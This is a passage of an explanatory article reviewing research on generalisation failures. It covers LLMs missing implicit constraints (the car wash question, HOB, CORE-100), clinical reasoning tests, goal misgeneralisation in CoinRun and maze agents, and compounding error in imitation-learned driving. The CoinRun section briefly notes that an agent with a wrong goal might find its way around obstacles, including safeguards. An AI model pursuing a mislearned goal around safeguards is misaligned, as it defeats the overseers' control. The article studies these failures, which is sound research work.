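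Selectivity counts the two errors equally, but their consequences can be very different. Driving to collect a gift card wastes a little fuel, whereas walking to the car wash defeats the purpose of the trip. For errands like these, a bias towards the demanding action may be reasonable. It is less reasonable if the demanding action is itself expensive or risky, and in either case the bias is not evidence that the model has understood the situation.

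Most of the constraints the models missed were about presence, as in HOB. Pooled over the ten models, p_A was 0.73 for presence constraints and at least 0.92 for every other kind. GPT-5.4 recognised only 47% of presence constraints and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised all of them. In one scenario, a person wants new tyres fitted to a car and the shop is across the street. On average, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time.

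By then, developers may already have corrected their models' answers to the original question. Marina Danilevsky, another scientist interviewed by IBM, said that it no longer worked as a test because models had learned it from the internet. She added that a user's correction has no lasting effect on a model unless the developer trains it again. If she is right about the car wash, the results for tyres suggest that a model can learn the answer to one question and still get similar ones wrong.

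Li and colleagues added a clause stating the constraint and compared the results with those for an equally long clause that did not state it. Stating the constraint raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12, but made little difference to models that rarely missed constraints. So the weaker models could often use the fact when they were given it, even though they did not supply it themselves.

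### Prompts that seemed to help

If models can use a requirement once somebody states it, they may do better when told to identify the requirements first. Li and colleagues tested this on HOB by asking models to list the conditions necessary for the goal before answering. The share of all 500 prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten attempts rose from 65.8% to 74.8%, and Llama 4 Scout's share rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. In the March version of the paper, this looked like a partial solution.

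Llama 4 Scout's gain came from the prompts where the constraint was absent, on which its score rose from 28.4% to 58.2%. Its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0% where the constraint applied. The instruction seems to have made the model less likely to choose the demanding action in general, which lowered its accuracy on the questions the instruction was meant for.

GPT-5.4 improved on both types of prompt in HOB, so the instruction still looked useful for that model. On CORE-100, the same instruction raised the model's p_A by only 0.004 but its p_R by 0.049, so its selectivity fell. Nearly all the constraints GPT-5.4 missed on CORE-100 were about presence, which left room for improvement, but the instruction barely helped with them.

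Li and colleagues tested three instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the necessary conditions, and to break the goal into steps or resources. Selectivity fell in six of the 12 combinations. Only one gain remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, an increase of 0.041 when they told DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal.

Under a fourth instruction, models had to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. This raised DeepSeek R1's p_R by 0.31, cutting its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its p_A hardly changed, so a test containing only Active versions would not have shown the harm.

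Other prompts might work better, since the researchers tried only one wording of each instruction. It is also unclear why GPT-5.4 improved on HOB but not on CORE-100, because the two tests differ in their pairs, answer format and scoring.

A prompt that works on its own may also stop working inside a real product. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a structured reasoning prompt led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to recommend driving in all 100 trials of the car wash question. With the same structure inside a longer production prompt, the model recommended driving in none of 20 trials with one version and six of 20 with another. Every trial asked about washing the car, so the results don't show whether the prompt would also lead the model to recommend driving for an errand that doesn't require the car, such as picking up a gift card.

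Automatic grading can introduce the same bias. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers to CORE-100 prompts under two sets of instructions. When the instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 correctly. When they also described the scenario's usual constraint, it marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to prompts where that constraint did not apply. A developer who used such a grader to reward a model in training would teach the model to apply constraints that do not apply.

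### Whether the question is ambiguous

Some people blamed the question instead of the models. It does not mention where the car is, and someone who asks whether to walk to a car wash might have left the car there already. Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments, put the same choice to 10,000 people for Wunderlich. Of these, 71.5% chose driving, about the same as GPT-5, which was right in seven of ten attempts. The other 28.5% may have read the question differently or answered without thinking, and the poll results don't show which.

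The construction of CORE-100 gives the objection some further support. Li and colleagues dropped 15 candidate scenarios that still failed strict validation after a rewrite. Judging by its number, the car wash scenario from HOB, the most famous example, appears to be one of them. The problem could have been in either version of the scenario or in unnatural wording.

The models' explanations mostly do not fit the ambiguity defence, though. A model that assumed the car was already at the car wash would have had reason to mention it, but the typical answer was about fuel and the short distance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, then recommended walking. Claude Opus 4.5 is a possible exception. It suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, which would be good advice if the car were already there.

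Stronger evidence comes from questions where people agree. People had a clear preference in both versions of every presence scenario in CORE-100, yet the models missed 27% of the constraints. Ambiguity may explain some of the answers to the viral question, but not why models do so much worse on presence than on other constraints.

A model could also ask where the car is. Hay thought this would soon annoy users. That objection is reasonable for a 50-metre errand, but less so for an agent that has vague instructions and can delete files.

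### Medical questions with one unusual fact

Doctors also learn defaults, and a single unusual fact can make a default wrong. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek et al., 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a test of 100 multiple-choice questions written around such facts. It targets what psychologists call the *Einstellung effect*, in which a habit formed on earlier problems gets in the way of a better solution.

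In one question, a patient who was born without a brain takes blood thinners and has become less alert. The usual response is to scan the head for bleeding, but a brain bleed is impossible in this patient, so the right answer is to gather more information. Another question involves a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 followed the usual routine and suggested measuring again, this time on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

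The questions require little specialist knowledge, since Kim and colleagues kept only those that at least two of three physicians considered reasonable for a new medical graduate. Five other physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. GPT-4o and the Claude, Mistral and Llama models tested did worse, and the specialised medical models Medalpaca and Meditron scored close to zero. The models were also overconfident. Their answers agreed across 15 runs more than their accuracy justified, as one would expect from a fixed default.

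Later models did much better. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the same test on newer systems at their highest reasoning settings. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%. Its score and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning did not differ significantly from the physicians' scores. GPT-5.1 rejected repeating the blood pressure measurement and based its answer on the patient's condition. Claude Opus 4.1 was reliably right on 55% of the 20 questions that most of the physicians had got wrong.

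One reason for caution is that newer models may have seen the questions in training, since Kim and colleagues had published them online. Another is that mARC-QA, like a test made up only of Active versions, contains only questions where the familiar response is wrong. A model could therefore improve its score without weighing the facts any better if it had learned to distrust the obvious answer, or to ask for more information whenever that was an option.

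In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead built 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The second description in each pair replaces the key evidence so that a competing diagnosis becomes correct, but leaves most of the rest unchanged. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and found 96% of them sound.

The main measure is how often a model that diagnosed the first patient correctly repeats that diagnosis for the second, for whom it is wrong. The rate was 43.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 51.9% for GPT-5 and 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Out of every 100 pairs, GPT-5 diagnosed about 54 of the first patients correctly. For the second patients in those pairs, it repeated the first diagnosis in 28 cases, switched to the correct one in 16 and gave a different wrong diagnosis in 10.

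Gemini 2.5 Pro matched physicians on mARC-QA but failed most of the switches in MedEinst. This may be partly because the deciding fact is easier to notice in mARC-QA, where it can be as obvious as a missing brain. The correct diagnosis in MedEinst often depends on a subtle symptom, and Chen and colleagues chose cases in which two diagnoses were almost equally likely before the edit. GPT-5 ignored the key symptom altogether in more than 35% of its errors.

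Chen and colleagues also tested a fix, a system built on the open model Qwen3-32B. It lists the patient's symptoms separately from its first guesses, looks up evidence that would distinguish the candidate diseases, and penalises a diagnosis if expected symptoms are missing. On training cases, GPT-5 gave the system feedback after each wrong diagnosis, for up to three rounds, and the system stored the reasoning that eventually led to the correct one.

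Unlike most of the prompts on CORE-100, this fix still helped under paired scoring. The share of pairs with both diagnoses correct rose from 11.9% to 24.2%, and the rate of sticking to the old diagnosis fell from 43.5% to 33.8%. The evidence lookup and symptom checks accounted for more than half of each improvement, and the feedback accounted for the rest. But the training and test cases came from the same source and covered the same diseases, and the system still misdiagnosed at least one patient in about three-quarters of the pairs.

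## CoinRun: a game agent that learned to run right

Researchers cannot easily trace a chatbot's advice about car washes back to its training, because the training text is vast and mostly unpublished. In a simple video game, they can control every training example, leave out one kind of situation on purpose and see which rule the agent learns. In the game CoinRun, an agent learned to run to the right-hand end of each level, and kept doing so when the coin it was supposed to fetch was somewhere else. This is the standard example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal.

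*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test whether agents could play levels they had never seen. A character starts at the far left and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited.

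### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. The network received the screen pixels and chose a move. The coin was worth 10 points, and in every training level it lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The trained agent reached the coin reliably.

The researchers then placed the coin at random spots that the character could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The coin was visible on the screen, so the agent's input was complete. But the agent had no experience of a coin anywhere but the end of the level, and it did no further learning during the test.

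An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often, so Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and compared the trained agent with a trivial program that picked at random among three rightward moves. Over 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% and the trivial program in 55.50%. They suggest the small difference came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the end wall with the coin in view behind it.

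Langosco and colleagues instead calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Their trained agent missed it less often than that, so the coin may have influenced its path somewhat.

The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 in 100,000, was enough to make the agents pursue the coin much more reliably, and larger shares helped further. The reward and the network stayed the same.

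Variety in training does not always help this much. In a maze game, the same researchers trained an agent, a mouse, to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random inside a region around the corner. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large. This may be because heading for the corner was still a good way to start.

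In a third game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening a chest. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so almost any key was worth fetching. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

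### A correct reward and a wrong goal

The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But in every training level, the actions that maximised this reward would also have maximised a reward for reaching the right-hand end. A training update depends only on what the agent did and what reward followed, so no update could favour "get the coin" over "go right".

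The rule the agent learns then depends on the network and the training method. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal if it is simpler than the intended one or gives more frequent signs of progress, as collecting keys does compared with opening chests. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training didn't show whether colour or shape mattered, so a person with the same experience would also have had to guess.

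The CoinRun agent ran past the coin because it had learned to move right. This was a good choice only by that learned goal, and it scored poorly on the reward that had trained the agent. When the reward is wrong, by contrast, an agent can behave badly and still score well.

The same thing can happen without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion adjustable numbers, a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the model had to ask the user for their values. When the researchers asked for 6 + 2, the model replied "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The prompt had told it to give the result once it knew all the values, but every example included a question before the result.

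An agent can also create the unfamiliar situation itself. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. At first it was too unskilled to run short of trees, so chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it cleared nearly every tree in most copies of its world and earned almost nothing for a long time before learning to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, it cut them all down. The feedback was accurate in both versions, but in the second it came too late to help.

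### Training against the worst regret

Adding levels with a misplaced coin requires somebody to realise that the coin's position matters. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a form of training that searches for such levels automatically. It is based on *regret*, which measures how far an agent falls short of what was possible in a level:

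regret = (best possible expected reward in the level) − (the agent's expected reward in the level)

Ordinary training aims to maximize an agent's average reward, while training for *minimax expected regret* aims to minimize its regret when an adversary picks the levels to make that regret as high as possible.

Suppose the game has only two levels and reaching the coin gives a reward of 1. In level A, which makes up 99.9% of training, the coin is to the right of the start. In level B, it is to the left.

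| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Average reward | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that runs right | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Agent that fetches the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The averages differ by only 0.001, and training rarely finds the exact best policy, so it could easily settle on the agent that runs right. The adversary would always pick level B, where that agent gets no reward. Suppose fetching the coin is harder to learn, so that the second agent succeeds only 99% of the time in either level. In that case, the agent that runs right has the higher average reward, 0.999 to 0.99, but its worst regret is still higher too, 1 to 0.01.

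Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of each half of this example, for rewards scaled from 0 to 1. A level is "distinguishing" if pursuing the wrong goal there can reduce the agent's reward. If distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most α in average reward. A training method that accepts any agent within ε of the best average reward can therefore produce this one if α is no larger than ε. In contrast, an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible is also within ε of the best average reward on any mix of the available levels.

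The first theorem shows only that ordinary training can go wrong. The second assumes that distinguishing levels are available for training and that the reward is correct in them. For a real system, somebody would have to build a simulator that includes the rare situation and score the agent's behaviour in it correctly.

Regret also works better here than training on the levels with the lowest reward. If a wall blocks off the coin, every agent scores 0, so an adversary that minimises reward will keep choosing that level. An adversary that maximises regret won't choose it, because no agent could have scored higher and the regret is therefore also 0. When the researchers tried minimising reward in a maze game, unsolvable levels made up about 80% of the adversary's collection in most runs, and the agents failed to learn even ordinary levels.

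### What the grid-world experiments found

The researchers tested the idea in three maze games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and in the second, it was usually on a dish. In the third, training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, while test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried training with none.

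The share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed varied by game. In CoinRun, 2% was enough, while the corner and keys games needed about 10% and the dish game about 1%.

Two methods used regret to choose training levels. One stored up to 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trained the agent on them. The other, ACCEL, also made small edits to stored levels to produce similar ones. Both usually succeeded with fewer distinguishing levels than ordinary training needed. In the corner game, every version worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When ACCEL had exact regret values, it was robust in all three games, even with one distinguishing level in 100,000.

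Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible score in each level, which the researchers found with a program written for each game. In most real tasks nobody could do this, so they also tested an estimate that used the agent's highest score so far in that level instead. In the keys game, this estimate made ACCEL worse than ordinary training. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, the estimated regret is zero, although the true regret is two chests, so the method discards a level the agent needed to practise.

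The methods also failed when distinguishing levels were too rare to turn up. When there were none in training, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese. The designer therefore still has to choose edits that change the right thing, which is part of the original problem. Even some agents that did well overall failed at particular cheese positions.

Regret-based runs took nearly twice as long as ordinary ones, so some of their benefit could have come from longer training. To check this, the researchers extended ordinary training in the dish game from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. This fixed the problem when one level in 1,000 was distinguishing. With fewer distinguishing levels, ordinary training still did worse than most of the regret-based methods had done after 200 million steps.

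If the reward is unavailable in the new levels, a person can supply the missing information. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent record images from 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without any reward. Their algorithm then produced two guesses about what the original reward had been for, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one example image of each. After further training on the chosen guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. An agent that pursued both guesses, with no human choice, reached 65.42%. The algorithm belongs to the company Aligned AI, where Armstrong and another of the researchers worked. Its details are not public, so the result is hard to check.

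### Predicting which goal carries over

Training can leave several goals possible, and Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict which one an agent would adopt from its training history. They trained 298 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. In the tests, each agent faced each of 276 pairs of objects 100 times. Some of these objects had shapes that no agent had met in training.

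Each agent's choices fit a single ranking of the objects surprisingly well. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object one score per agent. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour did, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. The two teams used different networks and objects, so neither preference seems to be general. Features of the object from the first stage of training also still influenced choices after the second stage, even when the second object did not share them.

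To predict the choices, Brown and Young treated an object's value as the sum of the values of its colour and shape. In their simulation, each training stage raised the goal object's value to a fixed target, and more noticeable features received more of the increase. Suppose the target is 10 and shape receives three quarters of any increase. Training on a blue cross gives 7.5 to "cross" and 2.5 to "blue". If the agent then trains on a red cross, that object starts at 7.5 and needs only 2.5 more, of which "red" gets about 0.6. An agent trained only on the red cross would have given "red" 2.5. This matches their observation that a feature shared by both stages became stronger and limited the strength of the new one.

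The full model has 57 adjustable numbers and also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It predicted the more popular object in 87.7% of the clear cases, or 79.0% when Brown and Young counted only the episodes in which the agent reached one of the two objects. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.3% and 71.7% on these two measures. Brown and Young calculated these figures on the agents they used to fit the model, but its average error was almost the same on agents they had held back.

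Ignoring the order of the training stages barely reduced the model's accuracy, even though order clearly mattered for some agents. The model's estimates of how noticeable each feature was also had to come from agents already trained in these mazes, so it could not predict the goal of the first agent in a new kind of task. Brown and Young studied training in stages because developers also train language models in several stages, but they tested only one network design, in one kind of maze, with at most two stages.

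### A goal or a habit

Calling "go right" the CoinRun agent's goal may overstate what it learned. A trivial program that only moved right collected nearly as many coins as the agent, and few people would say that program wanted to reach the end of the level.

Some agents have clearly learned only a habit. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree that people can read. The agent trained on a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had learned to solve that exact grid without learning what the goal was, and it got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. The CoinRun agent was more flexible because it could handle arrangements of obstacles it had never seen.

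Langosco and colleagues tested what the CoinRun agent was pursuing by making the end wall passable. The agent ran through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases, so it was not trying to reach the wall. They also examined the critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. An agent seeking the place its critic rated highest would have stopped there. The agent's behavior fits a habit of moving right better than a search for a particular place.

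Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing some task well, whether or not the network represents that task internally. The CoinRun agent's habit of going right fits this definition, but we can't predict much from the definition about what the agent would do if something blocked its way.

Langosco and colleagues propose a stricter test of whether an agent is goal-directed. It compares how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were seeking some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule for reacting to what was in front of it. The agent counts as goal-directed if the first probability is higher. On a small grid, the test correctly classified skilful paths to the wrong place as goal-directed and aimless paths as not goal-directed. But the researchers had scripted those paths themselves, and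 they note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that their definition of goal misgeneralisation also requires low reward but does not formally state what counts as low.

A more practical test would be a CoinRun level where the only route to the right-hand end starts by going left. An agent with the goal of reaching that end should turn back, while an agent with only a habit of moving right should keep pushing against the obstacle. Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Armstrong and colleagues report trying this. The maze agent comes closer to passing, because the route to a corner of a maze often leads away from it at first, and the agent still reached the corner. "Goal" therefore seems a fairer word for what the maze agent learned than for what the CoinRun agent learned.

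The orderly choices that Brown and Young found are weaker evidence, since an agent that simply moves towards certain shapes would also produce a stable ranking. Looking inside the network could help. Brown and Young cite a 2023 study by Mini and colleagues, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, which found circuits that influence what a maze-solving agent pursues.

Whether an agent has learned a habit or a wrong goal affects how dangerous a failure can be. An obstacle stops an agent that is only following a habit, but an agent with a wrong goal may find a way around it, even if the obstacle is a safeguard.

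## Driving by imitation: what happens without corrections

The CoinRun agent acted throughout its training and missed out on reward whenever it died. An agent can also learn without acting. In *imitation learning*, a developer records an expert and trains a network to predict what the expert did in each situation. For a car, the recording pairs camera images with the driver's steering, throttle and braking. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains only on these pairs. It uses no reward, and its proxy objective is agreement with the recording.

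Recordings of ordinary driving are cheap and safe to collect, but they contain few examples of a driver correcting a drift. A good driver seldom drifts, so almost every image shows the road from the middle of the lane. An agent trained to imitate the driver is slightly less accurate and drifts a little. Its camera then shows the road from an angle that is rare in the recordings, so it steers less accurately and drifts further. In this process, which researchers call *compounding error*, the agent's own steering produces the out-of-distribution inputs.

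### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a drive has T steps, and each step costs 0 if it goes well and 1 if it goes badly. Let e be the copy's average error rate in situations from the expert's own driving, which is what a test on held-out recordings measures. Along the expert's route, the copy makes eT mistakes on average. In the worst case, the first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and every later step goes badly too, so one mistake can ruin up to T steps. Therefore

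extra cost ≤ eT × T = eT².

For e = 0.01 and T = 100, the limit is 100 bad steps, which is the whole drive. This can happen if all the errors fall on the first step, because an average error of 1% over 100 steps allows the first action to be wrong on every drive. If the copy instead has a 1% chance of leaving the route at each step and never gets back, about 37 of the 100 steps go badly on average, even though the copy scored 99% on the recordings.

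Now suppose the error rate is 1% in the situations the copy itself gets into. Then the expected number of mistakes is eT, or 1. Achieving this requires training data that includes those situations and what the expert would have done in them.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed collecting such data with *DAgger* (dataset aggregation). The developer first trains a copy on the expert's recordings, then lets the copy drive. The expert labels each situation the copy reaches with the correct action, which provides corrections where the copy goes wrong. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new copy and repeats the process.

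The figure of 1 counts mistakes and ignores how much damage each one does. Ross and colleagues therefore define u as the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The limit becomes

extra cost ≤ u × eT.

If the expert can always undo a mistake within five bad steps, u is 5 and the limit in the example is also 5. If a wrong turn of the wheel sends the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the limit rises to eT², or 100. DAgger shows the copy how to recover, so it doesn't help with mistakes that even the expert couldn't undo. Limiting the damage from those mistakes requires a lower error rate.

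DAgger's guarantee also requires many rounds of training, and the number grows roughly in proportion to uT. And e stays small only if some policy of the kind being trained can match the expert across all the collected situations.

### The racing game

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, where the kart can fall off at any point. A person steered with a joystick, and a linear model learned to predict the joystick's position from a shrunken image of the screen. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap of data, about 1,000 examples.

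With plain imitation, recording more laps did not reduce the number of falls per lap, because the laps were nearly all alike and new ones added no information about what to do near the edge. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually replaced the expert's control with a random mixture of learned policies, still led to about two falls per lap after 20 rounds.

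The game made every mistake recoverable by putting a fallen kart back in the centre of the track, which would not happen with a real car.

They also trained an agent to play *Super Mario Bros.*, using a near-perfect planning program as the expert. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a good distance, so its recordings never showed how to escape when pressed against one. Agents trained by plain imitation often got stuck there. Agents trained with DAgger reached such positions during training, were shown the correct action, and learned to free themselves.

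### Cars that stop and never restart

A stuck car can look much like a stuck Mario. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks in CARLA, a driving simulator, to imitate an expert program with full access to the simulator's state. The networks received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left".

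Some of the trained cars stopped and never started moving again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the *inertia problem*. The simulator recorded ten frames a second, so a 30-second wait at a red light would produce about 300 frames with the car standing still and only one in which the driver starts to accelerate. A network that learns "if the speed is zero, don't accelerate" is right in over 99% of those frames. This heuristic default works until the car stops without a good reason. The expert never did that, so the recordings had no example of how to start moving again from such a stop.

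More data did not solve the problem. This table shows results on empty roads for networks trained on 10 and 100 hours of driving. A timeout means the car failed to arrive in time, whether it was moving or standing still.

| Test conditions | Arrived (10 hours) | Arrived (100 hours) | Timed out (10 hours) | Timed out (100 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar town and weather | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
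| New town, familiar weather | 66% | 72% | 13% | 8% |
| New town and new weather | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |

In familiar conditions, the two networks look equally good. In the new town with new weather, the network trained on ten times the data timed out ten times as often. Codevilla and colleagues explain that most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so extra hours of driving data can strengthen the most common pattern faster than they add variety.

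The middle row shows the opposite trend, and networks that differed only in their random seed could drive very differently, so the difference between any two figures is weak evidence. But the researchers also counted trips that failed after the car had stood still for at least eight seconds without using the throttle. The share of these trips rose with the amount of training data, and the same trend appeared in a set of networks that they trained four times.

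Removing the speed input would not be a good solution, because a single image does not show how fast the car is moving. The researchers instead made the network predict the car's speed from the image as a second task. This encouraged it to learn visual signs of whether a car should be moving, such as a clear road or a green light. With 10 hours of data, the share of successful trips on empty roads in the new town and weather rose from 66% to 90%. In dense traffic, the share rose only from 13% to 24%, and some cars still got stuck.

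The recordings did contain one kind of recovery. For 20% of the time, the researchers added noise to the expert's steering so that the car drifted, then trained on the expert's corrections but not on the drift. This covers steering mistakes that somebody anticipated, but it doesn't produce needless stops to recover from. Anyone watching could easily correct such a stop by telling the car to go. In the terms used above, u is small, and the consequences are serious only because nobody is there to correct it.

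### Copying a by-product of the action

A car's speed is partly a result of what the driver has just done, so it can mislead a network that uses it to predict what the driver will do next. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is on in most frames where the driver is braking, so "brake if the light is on" predicts the driver's actions well. On the road, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so a network that follows this rule doesn't start braking. A network with the dashboard masked out has to rely on the pedestrian in front of the car and drives better, although it receives less information.

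This failure is called *causal confusion*, because the network treats an effect of the action as its cause. To produce it on purpose, de Haan and colleagues gave networks the expert's previous action as an extra input in several simple control tasks and video games. In *Pong*, they drew the previous action as a number in the corner of the screen. The network that saw the number predicted the expert's moves on held-out recordings better than one that did not see it, but it played worse.

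The same pattern appeared in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, set in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Networks that received the car's recent path predicted held-out recordings of driving better than networks without it, so a developer choosing by that score would have picked them. But they drove worse in the game, covering 46% less distance and needing more than twice as many interventions. They also had nearly twice as many collisions, though the number of collisions varied widely.

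*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the most common form of this failure the *copycat problem*, in which an agent that can infer its previous action repeats it. In smooth driving, the next action is nearly always close to the last one, so repetition gives a low loss, but it fails when the driver should do something new.

De Haan and colleagues tried to find which inputs caused the expert's actions. They trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs hidden, which gave them a policy for each subset. They could then run some of these policies and compare their scores, or ask the expert about situations where the policies disagreed most. With 30 inputs there are about a billion subsets, so they estimated the value of each input separately instead of trying every combination.

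In two simple control tasks, comparing scores identified the true causes within tens of trial runs. Asking the expert also worked in those tasks, but not in the video games. It took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds for one control task and tens of thousands for the other. The method also needs inputs that separate causes from by-products, and the researchers had not yet shown that it worked in realistic driving.

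Researchers still disagree about what causes these failures. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some blame the shift in situations that an agent's own actions create, rather than confusion about causes, and concludes that the problem remains unsolved under either diagnosis. Each instance has needed its own fix. The general remedy is to keep asking the expert, as DAgger does, which takes a lot of the expert's time. Both diagnoses support that remedy. If an expert labels situations where the car has stopped for no reason or the brake light is off when it should be on, the misleading clue no longer predicts the right action.

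### When plain imitation is enough

Foster, Block and Misra argued in 2024 that plain imitation is often better than the eT² limit suggests. That limit treats e as fixed, but longer recordings contain more examples, and this should reduce e. With n recorded drives of T steps each, the network trains on nT examples. If it uses the same policy at every step, its error rate can fall to about c/(nT), where c reflects how many different policies the network could have learned. Then

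eT² = (c/(nT)) × T² = cT/n.

The cost now grows in proportion to T, as with DAgger. If only the final outcome counts, such as whether the car arrives, the cost can be independent of T, because the chance of ever leaving the expert's route is at most eT = c/n. For c = 10 and 1,000 recorded drives, that chance is at most 1%, however long the drive is.

The result holds only if the network can represent the expert's policy and training uses the log loss, known as cross-entropy in classification. Driving may not meet these conditions. According to *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), later work found that errors build up again when the network cannot represent the expert. The simulated expert in CARLA knew the position of every pedestrian, including any the camera could not see, so no policy based on the camera could match it perfectly.

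The proof does not apply to steering, because it requires the copy to choose exactly the expert's action most of the time. The copy can do this when the actions are words or chess moves, but a steering angle is a continuous number, so the copy will almost always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can then grow exponentially with T. If each step increased a deviation by 10%, for example, one millimetre would become almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

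This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances fade if nobody touches the controls. The proof uses two systems whose demonstrations the learner cannot tell apart. The response that keeps one steady makes the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert.

The theorem covers smooth policies that choose one action at a time, either with no randomness or with the same amount everywhere. Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors grew less if the policy committed to several actions at once (*action chunking*) or was a diffusion model, which generates actions by a random process. Both techniques are common in robotics. Sufficiently varied demonstrations can also prevent errors from growing this way, which helps explain why adding noise to the expert's steering is useful. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential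 Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and more varied data. In an unstable system, however, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

### What human corrections add

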